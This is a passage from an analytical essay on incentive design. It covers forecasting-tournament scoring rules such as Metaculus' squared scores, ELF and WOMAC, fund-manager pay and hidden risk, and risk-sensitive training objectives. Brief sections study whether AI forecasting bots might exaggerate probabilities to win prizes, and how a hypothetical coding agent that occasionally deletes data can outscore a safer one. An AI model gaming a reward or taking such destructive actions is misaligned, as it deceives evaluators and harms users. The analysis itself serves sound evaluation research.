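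Concern for reputation can also make forecasters too cautious. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, compare the two pressures in one model. Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2%, a forecaster's private information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who take that forecast at face value will infer that her private information pointed to 4%, so if growth turns out to be 3%, her information will look inaccurate. If she forecasts 2.5% instead, they will infer that it pointed to 3%.

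A contest pushes her the other way. If many forecasters compete and those closest to the outcome share the prize, being right is worth more when few others are. Marinovic and colleagues' formula gives an equilibrium forecast of about 3.24% in this example. Forecasters who care about both reputation and the contest report honestly only if the two pressures balance exactly. The evidence from stock analysts is mixed. Two studies that Marinovic and colleagues cite found that analysts gave their private information too much weight, while another, on stock recommendations, found signs of herding.

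In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) found that when forecasters exaggerate to win a single prize, the average of their forecasts can become more accurate. Honest forecasters all use the same public information, so a simple average gives it too much weight, and exaggerating private information offsets this. In the growth example, with a very large crowd, exaggeration raises each person's mean squared error by about 6% but lowers the average forecast's error by about 42%.

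Witkowski and colleagues point out that some methods combine forecasts better than a simple average does. Some of these move the average away from 50% to correct for shared information, and they can use honest reports. An organiser who can make this correction has less to gain from forecasters' exaggeration, and one who needs to trust a single forecaster's number gains nothing from it.

### Metaculus and the squared score

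An organiser can divide the prize money among many forecasters and still make the payout grow faster than the score. Metaculus has done this since March 2024 by squaring each positive total Peer score. A forecaster's Peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between her logarithmic score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on each question add up to zero.

In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain illustrates the rule with five forecasters and a prize pool of $1,000. Three have positive totals of 1,200, 600 and 300, and receive $762, $190 and $48. The second forecasts as well as the first but joined halfway through, so she has half as many points and receives a quarter as much money as the first.

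The older rule paid people in proportion to an exponential of their scores. In some tournaments, a single person won more than 90% of the money, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early. Sylvain's companion post, *New Tournament Scoring*, describes the alternatives. Paying in proportion to the total score spread the money too thinly. Squaring the total concentrated the money moderately, and adding questions that everyone gets right didn't affect the division. The table shows how some of the rules would have divided past prize pools on average, and how much of her prize a good forecaster would keep if she joined halfway through.

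| Payout rule | Best forecaster's share | Top ten's share | Prize kept by a late joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of total Peer score | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of Peer score (20 equivalent questions) | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Exponential of Peer score (30 equivalent questions) | 31% | 65% | 3% |

The number of equivalent questions sets how steeply the exponential rises with a forecaster's average score. Sylvain compared the rules on simplicity, how much they concentrated the prizes, how they treated late joiners and the effect of easy questions. He didn't measure how much each rule rewards variance, so the comparison doesn't test Metaculus' description of the squared rule as "essentially proper".

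### How much the square pays for variance

Suppose a forecaster's Peer score averages μ per question with a standard deviation of σ, and that the N questions are independent. Her total S then has a mean of Nμ and a variance of Nσ². Treat her rivals' totals as fixed and ignore the floor at zero for now. Since the average of a square is the squared mean plus the variance,

E[S²] = N²μ² + Nσ².

The first term is the reward for her average score, and the second is the reward for variance. The second is σ²/(Nμ²) times as large as the first, so it matters less as the number of questions, N, grows. For μ = 20 and σ = 60, the second term is 45% of the first at 20 questions, 9% at 100 and 2% at 400.

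Correlated questions undo much of this. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, the variance term becomes

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At 400 questions, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the variance term from 2% to about 47% of the squared mean. At that correlation, the term never falls below 45%, however many questions there are. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight, which helps if the organisers notice that the questions are related.

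An exponential payout would have rewarded variance much more than the square did. With 30 equivalent questions and normally distributed totals, the same forecaster's variance over 400 independent questions would raise her expected payout by about 50% under the exponential, but by only 2% under the square. That is a good reason to prefer the square, although Sylvain doesn't mention it.

Honest forecasts also have variance, so these percentages don't measure how much a forecaster gains by exaggerating. To measure that gain, suppose she believes each event has a 75% chance, her rivals all report 60%, and she gives the same report on every question. The next table includes the floor at zero and assumes her share of the prize pool is small.

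| Independent questions | Most profitable report | Gain in expected prize over reporting 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 51% |
| 100 | 78% | 6% |
| 400 | 76% | 0.4% |

At 400 questions, the rule is close enough to proper that few people would bother to exaggerate. At 20, it isn't close at all.

If a forecaster's average Peer score is zero, her expected payout comes entirely from the variance of her scores. Her total is as likely to be negative as positive, and negative totals count as zero, so her expected payout is about Nσ²/2. Doubling the standard deviation of her scores quadruples that payout. This holds for any number of questions, because her expected total stays at zero.

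The best forecasters face a different incentive because the prize pool is fixed. If a forecaster's total is S and her rivals' squared totals sum to R, her share is S²/(S² + R). This curve bends upward until her share reaches 25% and downward after that. The leader in Sylvain's example, with 76% of the money, would therefore lose by adding variance and might gain by hedging. In Sylvain's comparison, the best forecaster received 21% on average, close to the 25% point where the curve is straight.

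Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, and gives that money to forecasters with higher scores. This saves administrative costs but raises the score needed to win any money. The third forecaster in Sylvain's example would now get nothing instead of $48, so she would have more reason to gamble on a slightly higher total.

Prediction market tournaments have a similar problem. Manifold Markets notes that a trader can lose money on a market but can't receive a negative tournament prize, which encourages concentrated, high-variance bets. It proposed reducing prizes for traders whose profits were volatile or came from only a few markets or days, but said it didn't yet know how well this would work.

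### The AI forecasting-bot tournaments

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots, programs that research a question and submit a probability without human help. Metaculus' analysis of the spring 2026 tournament covers 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Bots that Metaculus didn't run itself competed for $50,000 in prizes. A team of top bots averaged 1.25 points per question less than a team of professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

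The tournament ranked bots by the sum of their spot Peer scores, which count only the forecast in place at one set time. The prize formula doesn't appear in the analysis. Under Metaculus' general guide, the squared rule applies to new tournaments from March 2024 on, so the 2025 and 2026 bot tournaments presumably used it. Ranking by the sum limits how much a bot can gain from a short lucky run. A bot called futuresearch had one of the five highest averages but finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

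The squared rule gives the strongest bots little reason to exaggerate. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions (95% interval 15.2 to 22.6), which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. If the questions were independent, variance would add only about 1% to the winner's squared mean and about 3% to the tenth-place bot's. It would add about 40% for a bot with the winner's standard deviation but an average of only 3 points. With a correlation of 0.05 between questions, even the winner's figure would rise to about 15%.

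Luck affects scores more in shorter contests. Metaculus (2026) announced 300 to 500 questions for the summer tournament, but it also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week rounds with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes each. If the squared rule applies there and GreeneiBot2 kept the same average and standard deviation, variance would raise its expected squared score about 5% above the square of its mean score. Bots can also join the main tournament at any time with zero points, and late entrants have fewer questions over which luck can average out.

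There is no good evidence that bots exaggerate to win prizes. Metaculus' spring analysis compares scores and design features but reports no test for exaggeration. Bot makers' descriptions of their bots suggest that they try to reduce variance. GreeneiBot2 combines several runs of its models, and the best open-source bot usually takes the median of several models' forecasts. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo.

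Correlated questions would give a bot the best opportunity to gain from exaggerated forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark on which many answers depend on who wins the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose every event has an 80% chance if one candidate wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and each candidate is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster reports 50% throughout and always gets a quadratic score of 0.75. A forecaster that assumes the first candidate will win reports 80% throughout and averages 0.84 if that candidate wins and 0.48 otherwise. It therefore has about an even chance of beating every honest forecaster, and adding similar questions doesn't reduce that chance. According to the paper, it is unclear whether current models do this, partly because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

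A bot's forecasts may be overconfident because it overestimates how much it knows or because its training affected how it uses the probability scale, so overconfidence alone doesn't prove that the bot was exaggerating to win the prize. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models with five different strictly proper scores as rewards, and the resulting models forecast differently.

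A better test would compare the same bot's forecasts with and without a prize at stake. This could be done on Metaculus, where bots can enter the main tournament for humans, the Metaculus Cup, but can't win money in it. If a bot gave more extreme probabilities on similar questions in the tournament where it could win money, that would be evidence that its maker designed it to win.

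## Tournament rules that make honest forecasting pay

A tournament that gives its prize to the highest total score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, even if the score itself is proper. Witkowski and colleagues proved that a better formula for choosing the winner can't fully solve this problem. If the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins, with no element of chance, honesty can't always be a forecaster's single best strategy.

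### Why the winner must depend partly on chance

The proof works by counting. Take one yes-or-no event and hold everyone else's forecasts fixed. Any report a forecaster makes has one of four results: she wins in both cases, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. She can report any probability from 0 to 1, so many different reports must lead to the same result. Suppose she believes the probability is 70%, and reports of 70% and 85% both win exactly when the event happens. She then has no reason to prefer the honest report. With m events, there are 2^m possible outcomes and 2^(2^m) sets of outcomes in which she could win. The argument still holds because the number of sets is finite (65,536 for four events).

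A deterministic rule can make honesty no worse than lying. For example, an organiser could always give the prize to the same person, but that would be pointless. A random draw can make honesty better than lying because the chance of winning can vary as finely as the forecast does.

### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues' own rule is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. Once the outcome of an event is known, ELF gives each of the n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

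(1/n) · (1 + own score − average score of the others),

and then draws the winner. The score can be any proper score that stays between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score. The chances always add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 2/n.

ELF builds on the competitive scoring rule that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. Their rule pays each forecaster the difference between her own score and the average of the others' scores, so the payments add up to zero. ELF turns these payments into chances of winning a single prize.

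A forecaster's report affects her own score but not the others', so the report that maximises her expected score also maximises her chance of winning. Under a proper score, that is her honest report. This holds for risk-averse forecasters too, since there is only one prize.

Suppose Ana believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, while Ben believes and reports 90%. The table shows Ana's chance of winning under ELF with the quadratic score.

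| Ana's report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating would quadruple her chance if the highest score won, but under ELF it costs her about one percentage point.

The table also shows that ELF gives the better forecaster only a slight advantage. If Ana is right about the 80%, she is the better forecaster, but she wins only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that for two forecasters and one event, no rule that strictly rewards honest reporting can give the better forecaster a larger advantage, as long as the rule treats forecasters alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always gives the more accurate one the better chance. They also proved that no such rule can use the logarithmic score to measure accuracy, because that score's penalties have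 no limit.

However, picking the forecaster with the highest score can be worse than picking one at random. Witkowski and colleagues noted in 2018 that even a perfect forecaster may have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 50% and three forecasters who report 10%, 50% and 90%. One of the two extreme forecasters always scores highest. ELF would give the perfect forecaster a 38.7% chance of winning and the other two 30.7% each.

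### Why dividing by the total score fails

A seemingly simpler rule, which sets each forecaster's chance of winning equal to her share of the total score, distorts the incentive to forecast honestly because the total depends on the outcome.

In Witkowski and colleagues' example, one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and her only rival reports 100%. She has a 71% chance of winning if she reports 50% honestly and a 74% chance if she reports 80%. If the event doesn't happen, her rival scores zero and she wins whatever her own score is, so she benefits from a report that scores better if it does happen. Under ELF, reporting 80% instead of 50% would lower her chance of winning from 62.5% to 58%.

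The distortion can be much larger when there are many forecasters. Suppose a large number of them all report 90%. If the event happens, their total score is about five times what it would be otherwise, so each point earns about a fifth as much of the prize. Someone who believes the probability is 75% would then do best by reporting about 37%.

Multiplying scores can cause a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster is paid her quadratic score times her rival's reported probability, which she can't affect. If she thinks her rival already knows the answer, she expects to be paid only when the event happens, so she should claim 100% however likely she thinks the event is. ELF adds and subtracts the others' scores, so honesty remains best even if seeing her rivals' forecasts would change her mind.

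Dividing by the total does work when the total is fixed. In a play-money prediction market, the organiser can draw the winner with probability proportional to each trader's balance. As long as no money leaves the system, traders then do best by maximising their expected balance.

### Tournaments with many events

ELF can cover many events by averaging each forecaster's chances of winning across them, which is the same as holding the lottery on one event picked at random. Honesty remains the best strategy however closely the events are related. But with n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster in a tournament of 100 would win at most 2% of the time, even after thousands of events.

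Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points wins the prize. Better forecasters win more lotteries on average, so the best forecaster's chance of winning the tournament approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows. The points can also be used to rank all the forecasters in tournaments with several prizes.

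Honest forecasting is the best strategy under I-ELF only if a forecaster can learn nothing about the other events from one event's outcome or from other people's forecasts of it. She can then treat each lottery separately, and a better chance of winning any one of them always improves her chance of winning overall.

Forecasters can benefit from misreporting if the events are related. Suppose three events will either all happen or all fail. Ana puts the chance at 50%, and Ben reports 100% on each. If Ana reports 50% throughout, her expected chance of winning at least two of the three lotteries is 63.7%. Reporting 60% raises this to 64.8%. If the events fail, Ben's forecasts are so bad that she will almost certainly win anyway, so she gains by improving her chances if they happen. The gain here is small, and Witkowski and colleagues suspect that mild correlations do little harm.

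Organisers can run either version with just a spreadsheet. With I-ELF, they can let people forecast some events after others have finished, but they must not draw any winners until all the forecasts are in, or people could adjust their forecasts based on the standings.

### A lottery on the total score

Frongillo and colleagues give up exact honesty in order to find good forecasters faster. They add up each forecaster's quadratic scores and draw the winner with probability proportional to

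exp(η · total score),

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. Machine-learning researchers know this formula as multiplicative weights. It has the same form as the exponential payouts that Metaculus abandoned, but with a very small η the curve is almost straight over the range that one event can affect.

If a forecaster believes an event is 75% likely, has only a small chance of winning, and faces rivals whose scores don't depend on the outcome, her best report is about 86% at η = 1 but 75.02% at η = 0.0025. More generally, Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η away from a forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever her rivals do. At η = 0.0025, that limits exaggeration to one percentage point. Unlike ELF's guarantee, this one assumes that seeing her rivals' forecasts wouldn't change a forecaster's belief.

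An organiser can get a similar guarantee by adding random noise to each total score and giving the prize to the highest result. With enough noise, a tiny change in a score that could otherwise decide the contest only slightly changes the chance of winning.

The drawback is that a small lead raises a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly. At η = 0.0025, a forecaster who is 100 points ahead of a rival is only 1.28 times as likely as the rival to win. To be 20 times as likely, she needs a lead of about 1,200 points. If she averages 0.1 points per event more than her rival, she needs about 12,000 events to build that lead.

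### How many events it takes to find a good forecaster

Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared difference between her beliefs and the true probabilities. They then ask how many independent events a rule needs to pick someone within ε of the best forecaster, with a chance of failure of at most δ. For I-ELF, which their paper simply calls ELF, they show that

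5(n − 1)/ε² · ln(4(n − 1)/δ)

events are enough. For the lottery on total scores, with η = ε/40, the number is

200/ε² · ln(2n/δ).

The I-ELF figure grows in proportion to n log n, and the other grows only with log n. The table gives both figures for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, along with the number that would be enough if the highest score won and everyone still forecast honestly.

| Forecasters | I-ELF | Lottery on total scores | Highest score, with honest forecasters |
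|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 440,000 | 170,000 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 68 million | 260,000 | 2,400 |

I-ELF's guarantee is better in a small tournament but much worse in a large one. These are worst-case guarantees, so a rule may often succeed with far fewer events. But the standard of success is also loose, since a forecaster who misses every true probability by 30 percentage points has an average squared error of 0.09 and so counts as close enough to a perfect one. Cutting ε to 0.01 would multiply all these event counts by 100.

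Real tournaments are far smaller. Frongillo and colleagues describe Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest as having 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. But 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, and the contest could score only the games the teams played, about 63.

With so few events, the winner under I-ELF would be decided mostly by luck. Suppose one perfect forecaster, who is certain and right about every game, faces 99 others who are certain and wrong about every game. She has only a 2% chance of winning each lottery, so over 63 games she averages 1.26 points and gets three or more points only 13% of the time. At least one of the others gets three or more points over 90% of the time.

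Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events needed grows at least in proportion to log(n)/ε², even if the organiser knows what every forecaster truly believes. They also show that for any exactly honest rule that awards one point per event, as I-ELF does, the number grows at least as fast as n log n. It is not known whether another kind of exactly honest rule could need fewer events. The question matters in practice because forecasters may still waste time studying their rivals under an approximately honest rule. A smaller η leaves less to gain from this but requires more events.

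In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) prove that the lottery on total scores still works for correlated events if each event is strongly tied to no more than b events, but the number of events it needs grows with the square of b. Their example is local elections, where races in the same state move together. Their guarantee also requires that the events not strongly tied to a given event together shift its probability by less than ε/20. At ε = 0.1 that is half a percentage point, and a national swing toward one party would often shift the probabilities in a close race by much more.

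### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

In *WOMAC* ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead keep the winner deterministic. They attribute the incentive problem to noise in the outcomes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens. A forecaster who said 6% gets almost the same terrible score as one who said 1%, even though 6% was a very good forecast. WOMAC scores forecasters against an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome, and it calculates that estimate from the other forecasters' reports.

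To score one forecaster on one question, WOMAC sets aside her forecasts and the outcome of that question. It uses the remaining questions to find her most accurate peers, for example the top 5%, and averages their forecasts on the question being scored. Her penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and that average. The forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins. In the example, if the best peers average 4%, the forecaster who said 6% gets a penalty of 0.0004, compared with 0.88 when scored against the outcome.

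Srinivasan and colleagues support this design by proving that honest reporting would be an equilibrium if an organiser could score everyone against the true probabilities. They assume that questions are independent, and that forecasters' errors are unrelated to each other and spread evenly around the truth, as in a bell curve. Under similar assumptions, they also prove that the best forecaster is more likely to win when the organiser scores people against a less noisy estimate of the truth.

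They don't prove that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC itself, which judges reports against an estimate rather than the truth. The impossibility theorem also applies to WOMAC, because the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. So at most, WOMAC can make honesty the best response to rivals who are likely to be honest too.

WOMAC seems weakest when a forecaster has private information. Suppose she hears that a merger has collapsed and lowers her probability from 60% to 10%, while her best peers haven't heard and still average 60%. Under the ordinary quadratic penalty, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she honestly reports 10% and 0.34 if she reports 60%. Under WOMAC, her penalty is 0.25 if she reports 10% and zero if she reports 60%, whatever happens to the merger. Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to start guessing each other's forecasts, because the rule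 selects peers by their accuracy against real outcomes. That keeps weak forecasters from setting the standard, but it doesn't help when the strong ones have all missed the same news.

The tests on real data cover only the statistical side. Srinivasan and colleagues used data from the Astral Codex Ten blog's 2023 contest, with 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions, and from a US intelligence research programme with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone on them, and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on 10 other questions. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on the other questions substantially better than ordinary scores. In the blog's contest, the number of forecasters made little difference.

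This is good evidence that WOMAC gets more information out of a short tournament. But the evidence is about how well the scores sort the whole field, and distance from the best peers may separate bad forecasters from good ones more reliably than it picks the very best. The participants also made their forecasts under other rules, so the data can't show how people would behave if they knew WOMAC would score them.

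### Why organisers still rank by score

Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either ELF or Frongillo and colleagues' rule by 2025. They tested WOMAC only on past contests. Metaculus still ranked the bots in its spring 2026 tournament by total score, and it isn't clear that any other organiser has switched since.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to randomness. An organiser who uses a lottery may have to explain why the prize went to someone with a worse record than the runner-up. A competitive scoring rule could avoid the draw by splitting the money, giving each forecaster a share equal to her chance of winning under ELF. But organisers often want one large prize because it attracts more publicity and is cheaper to pay out than many small ones.

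A lottery may also reward effort too little. Sempere and Lawsen recommend giving forecasters lottery tickets according to their scores, but warn that the number of tickets is hard to set. If it rises too slowly with the score, people have little reason to do more than copy the crowd. If it rises too fast, forecasters again gain by exaggerating. Under ELF, the chance of winning rises slowly with the score. With 100 entrants and a prize of $10,000, the average entrant can expect $100. One who works hard enough to raise her quadratic score by 0.05 on every event can expect only $5 more.

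Forecasters also compete for reputation. Anyone can calculate the ordinary scores from published forecasts and outcomes, so a forecaster who wants to be known as the best has a reason to chase the top score regardless of who wins the lottery. On Kaggle, for instance, recruiters look for the people behind the best-performing models. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can enter many competitions and publicise only their best results, so a failed gamble does little harm to their reputation. Keeping the winners anonymous would weaken this motive, but organisers might then have to offer larger cash prizes.

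## Reward designs that remove the gain from added variance

Unlike a forecaster, who only reports a probability, a fund manager, salesman or AI agent takes actions that affect both the average result and how widely results vary. For such agents, the simplest remedy is a reward that is linear for losses as well as gains. Making results more variable without changing their average then leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged, and a gamble that lowers the average result also lowers the expected reward.

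### Linear pay and the floor beneath it

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, show that an employer gains nothing from convex pay if the employee can gamble freely. In their model, the employee chooses how hard to work and privately sees how the work is going. He can then add zero-mean noise to the result before the employer sees it.

Suppose a salesman earns a dollar for each sale after the first 60 and can make at most 100 sales. If he is heading for 50, he earns nothing by playing safe and $20 on average by gambling on an even chance of 0 or 100. Whatever number of sales he expects, gambling on those two outcomes pays an average of 40 cents per expected sale. If the employer instead paid 40 cents for every sale, the salesman would have no reason to gamble, and his average pay and his reason to work would be the same as when he gambled.

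Barron and colleagues prove that when a risk-neutral agent can gamble and can lose only a limited amount, a linear contract earns the employer the most. If the agent couldn't gamble, the employer would prefer to save high pay for the very best results, because that motivates work cheaply. If adding risk costs the agent something, a slightly convex contract is best.

Passing losses on in full amounts to selling the project to the agent. Suppose a project will be worth between 0 and 200, with an average of 110. An agent who buys it for 100 bears every loss, but she needs to have the 100. If she has only 10, the principal could sell her the whole project for 10, or he could take her 10 and give her half of whatever the project is worth. The second option leaves him 65 on average if she works as hard as before. Her pay is still linear, so she gains nothing from gambling, but she has only half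 as much reason to work.

Large possible losses make even a small linear share expensive. Suppose a trader's result can fall anywhere between a loss of $1 billion and a gain of $100 million, and her pay can't go below zero. For her pay to rise or fall by 1% of any change in the result, the employer would have to pay her $10 million for a result of zero. Most employers would rather pay nothing for a result of zero, which makes the schedule convex again because losses no longer reduce her pay.

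Engineers who train an AI system can subtract a loss of any size from its reward, although this has no effect beyond any limit the task places on losses. The penalty also applies only if the loss occurs in training and the reward records it. Fund management shows the problem that can arise when a large loss is possible but hasn't occurred yet.

### How luck imitates skill

Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers with no special ability can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior investment performance. They can also capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled managers.

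A gamble that gains 4% with probability 1/1.04, or about 96%, and otherwise loses everything has no expected gain, because it turns $100 into $104 or nothing, for an average of exactly $100. But a manager who repeats it every year has an 82% chance of gaining 4% five years in a row. If she does, her returns over those years are the same as those of a manager who can reliably earn 4% a year, so any scheme based on returns must pay both the same. If pay can't fall below zero, the unskilled manager can expect at least 82% of what the skilled one gets, whatever the formula.

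Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, explain how a trader could build a similar gamble. He invests $500 million in the S&P 500 share index and sells options that entitle the buyers to the whole fund if the index drops below a certain level by the end of the month. Market prices imply about a 1 in 20 chance of this, so buyers pay him about 5% of the fund's value. If the drop doesn't happen, he beats the market by 5% and collects a bonus of about $5 million. This is legal unless he tries to hide it, and a trader with a less obvious version of the strategy may sincerely believe he has talent.

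Investors would need a very long record to tell skilled managers from unskilled ones. Noe and Young consider an investor who starts out thinking a manager is equally likely to be skilled or not. She would need 38 years of returns 8% above the market to be 95% sure of his skill. If the returns were 4% above the market, she would need 75 years.

### Deferral, clawbacks and penalties

Banks and regulators have proposed paying bonuses later and taking them back if results turn bad. Suppose a manager repeats the 4% gamble for five years with a fund that starts each year at $100 million, and receives 20% of the gains. The table shows the yearly bonuses.

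| Pay rule | Pay if the fund survives | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus every year | $4.00 million | $3.56 million |
| One bonus after five years | $4.33 million | $3.56 million |
| Bonus every year, all returned if the fund collapses | $4.00 million | $3.29 million |
| One bonus after five years, and a $20 million penalty if the fund collapses | $4.33 million | 0 |

Deferral doesn't lower her average pay, because the gains compound while she waits. The clawback lowers it by only 8%. Foster and Young derived general bounds on how much unskilled managers can capture, and found that the amount remains substantial with postponed pay, clawbacks or even outright penalties.

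The $20 million penalty in the last row works because it is 20% of the fund's loss, which makes her pay linear again. Any smaller penalty would leave the gamble profitable, but few managers could pay $20 million. Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties are effective. Some banks have proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble, but Noe and Young point out that a riskier bank must pay more interest on such bonds, which compensates the managers for the risk they created.

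Another approach is to make managers put up a deposit. Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, designed schemes that only the best managers agree to join, even though investors see just one period of returns. The schemes presumably suit managers who have enough money of their own to lose.

Investors also benefit from seeing what a manager holds. Her returns look the same as a skilled manager's until the collapse, but her positions would show that she had sold options on the whole fund. Noe and Young warn that borrowing to bet on currencies or selling insurance against defaults can have the same effect and look more normal. Investors who see the positions can at least ask where the extra 4% comes from.

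### Pay dates that depend on performance

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) studies a manager who can secretly take any gamble with no expected gain. Investors judge her skill by her returns and give her more money when returns are good. Under short-term contracts, she has most reason to gamble if she is impatient, skilled managers earn a lot for the risk they take, and their skill still works in a larger fund. Managers who showed early promise and then disappointed, called "fallen stars", are especially prone to gambling.

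In a simplified version of the model, the manager's best gamble is to sell insurance against disasters. She also adds noise to the premium she collects so that investors can't tell from her returns what she has done. Many hedge funds charge a performance fee only when the fund passes its previous peak. Makarov and Plantin find that this rule doesn't generally stop the gambling if investors move their money in response to results.

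One proposed solution is a long-term contract in which both the payment date and the promised amount depend on the manager's cumulative performance. Gambling can improve her reputation only temporarily, because a long enough record reveals her true skill. The promised payment is always at least what she could earn elsewhere, so she has no reason to renegotiate. This supports the idea behind deferral and clawbacks, but suggests that the delay should depend on performance rather than be the same for everyone.

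### Failures that a test has not yet seen

An evaluator who ranks AI systems by average score is much like an investor who sees only returns. This is an inference from the arithmetic of hidden risk, since the work on fund managers didn't test AI systems.

Suppose one coding agent earns 70 points on every task. Another earns 75 on 999 tasks out of 1,000, but on the remaining one it deletes data and loses 20,000 points, so its average is about 55. In a test of 500 tasks, there is a 61% chance that the second agent never fails this way and scores 5 points per task more than the first. The evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. A developer who selects agents by the 500-task test will therefore often pick the worse one, even if nobody intended to take a risk.

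Reading the agent's actions is like seeing a fund's positions. A record of commands might show that the agent routinely deletes files without a backup, even if this has caused no harm so far. Evaluators can also stage the dangerous situation, which an investor can't do with a market crash.

### Training objectives that penalise risk

Designers can also train the agent to maximise something other than its average reward. The table compares a steady policy that always earns 50 with a risky one that earns 60 with 90% probability and 10 otherwise. R is the total reward from one run.

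| Objective | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, E[R] | 50 | 55 |
| Exponential, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β = −0.01 | 50 | 53.7 |
| Exponential, with β = −0.1 | 50 | 32.4 |
| Mean minus variance, E[R] − λ·Var[R], with λ = 0.005 | 50 | 53.9 |
| Mean minus variance, with λ = 0.05 | 50 | 43.8 |
| Average of the worst 80% of runs | 50 | 53.8 |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | 50 | 10 |
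| Logarithm, E[log R], converted back to a certain reward | 50 | 50.2 |

The exponential objective encourages risk when β is positive, as in training on the best of several attempts. For β close to zero, *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The approximation works well at β = −0.01, but at β = −0.1 it puts much less weight on the bad outcome than the exponential does.

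The average of the worst α share of runs is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Training programs often use an equivalent form, the largest value over all thresholds η of

η − (1/α) · E[max(0, η − R)].

The logarithm, a concave transform, needs no setting, but it works only for positive amounts.

Any of these objectives can offset a convex reward if the risk aversion is strong enough. The owner of the firm with a debt of 100 got 10 from the safe project, and either 80 or nothing from the gamble that left the firm with 180 or 20. With β = −0.1, the gamble is worth 6.9 to her, so she keeps the safe project. With β = −0.01, it is worth 32, so she still gambles. At both values of β, risk aversion gives her no reason to consider how much the lender loses.

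### Experiments with the exponential objective

Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid in which the shortest path runs along a cliff. The average path was 17.0 steps with β = −0.01, about 15.5 with β = 0 and 15.0 with β = 0.01. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses in this grid, so a longer path away from the cliff protects it only against its own random choices.

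They also trained agents to invest in large US companies, using data from 2013 to 2019, and tested them on 2021 to 2023. With three negative values of β, the agents gained between 22% and 46%. The risk-neutral agent lost 90%, and the risk-seeking agents lost between 50% and 85%. The gap probably reflects unstable training as much as attitudes to risk, since an agent that loses 90% is also doing badly by the risk-neutral standard. The results are also hard to reconcile, because two of the three profitable settings have a negative ratio of return to volatility. An existing method based on CVaR gained 47%, compared with 22% for the value of β that the researchers had selected in advance using 2020 data.

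In another example, the agent gave insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. It could see only the patient's current blood glucose, not meals. The version with β = −0.01 kept glucose stable, while a risk-neutral agent trained by a different algorithm lowered it to a fatal level. According to Jonnalagadda and colleagues, risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions of their own method also gave too much insulin.

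A strongly negative β can make training fail. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) used another grid with a cliff, where the agent sometimes slipped to a random neighbouring square. Moderately negative values produced longer, safer paths, but with β = −10 the agent couldn't reach its goal. The researchers attribute this to the very large numbers that the exponential produces. If the agent loses one point on each of 20 moves, the exponential without discounting is exp(200), which has 87 digits. Their method works with logarithms of these values and limits the size of each update. This made learning more stable, though they say it may not be enough for every task.

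### Learning only from the worst runs

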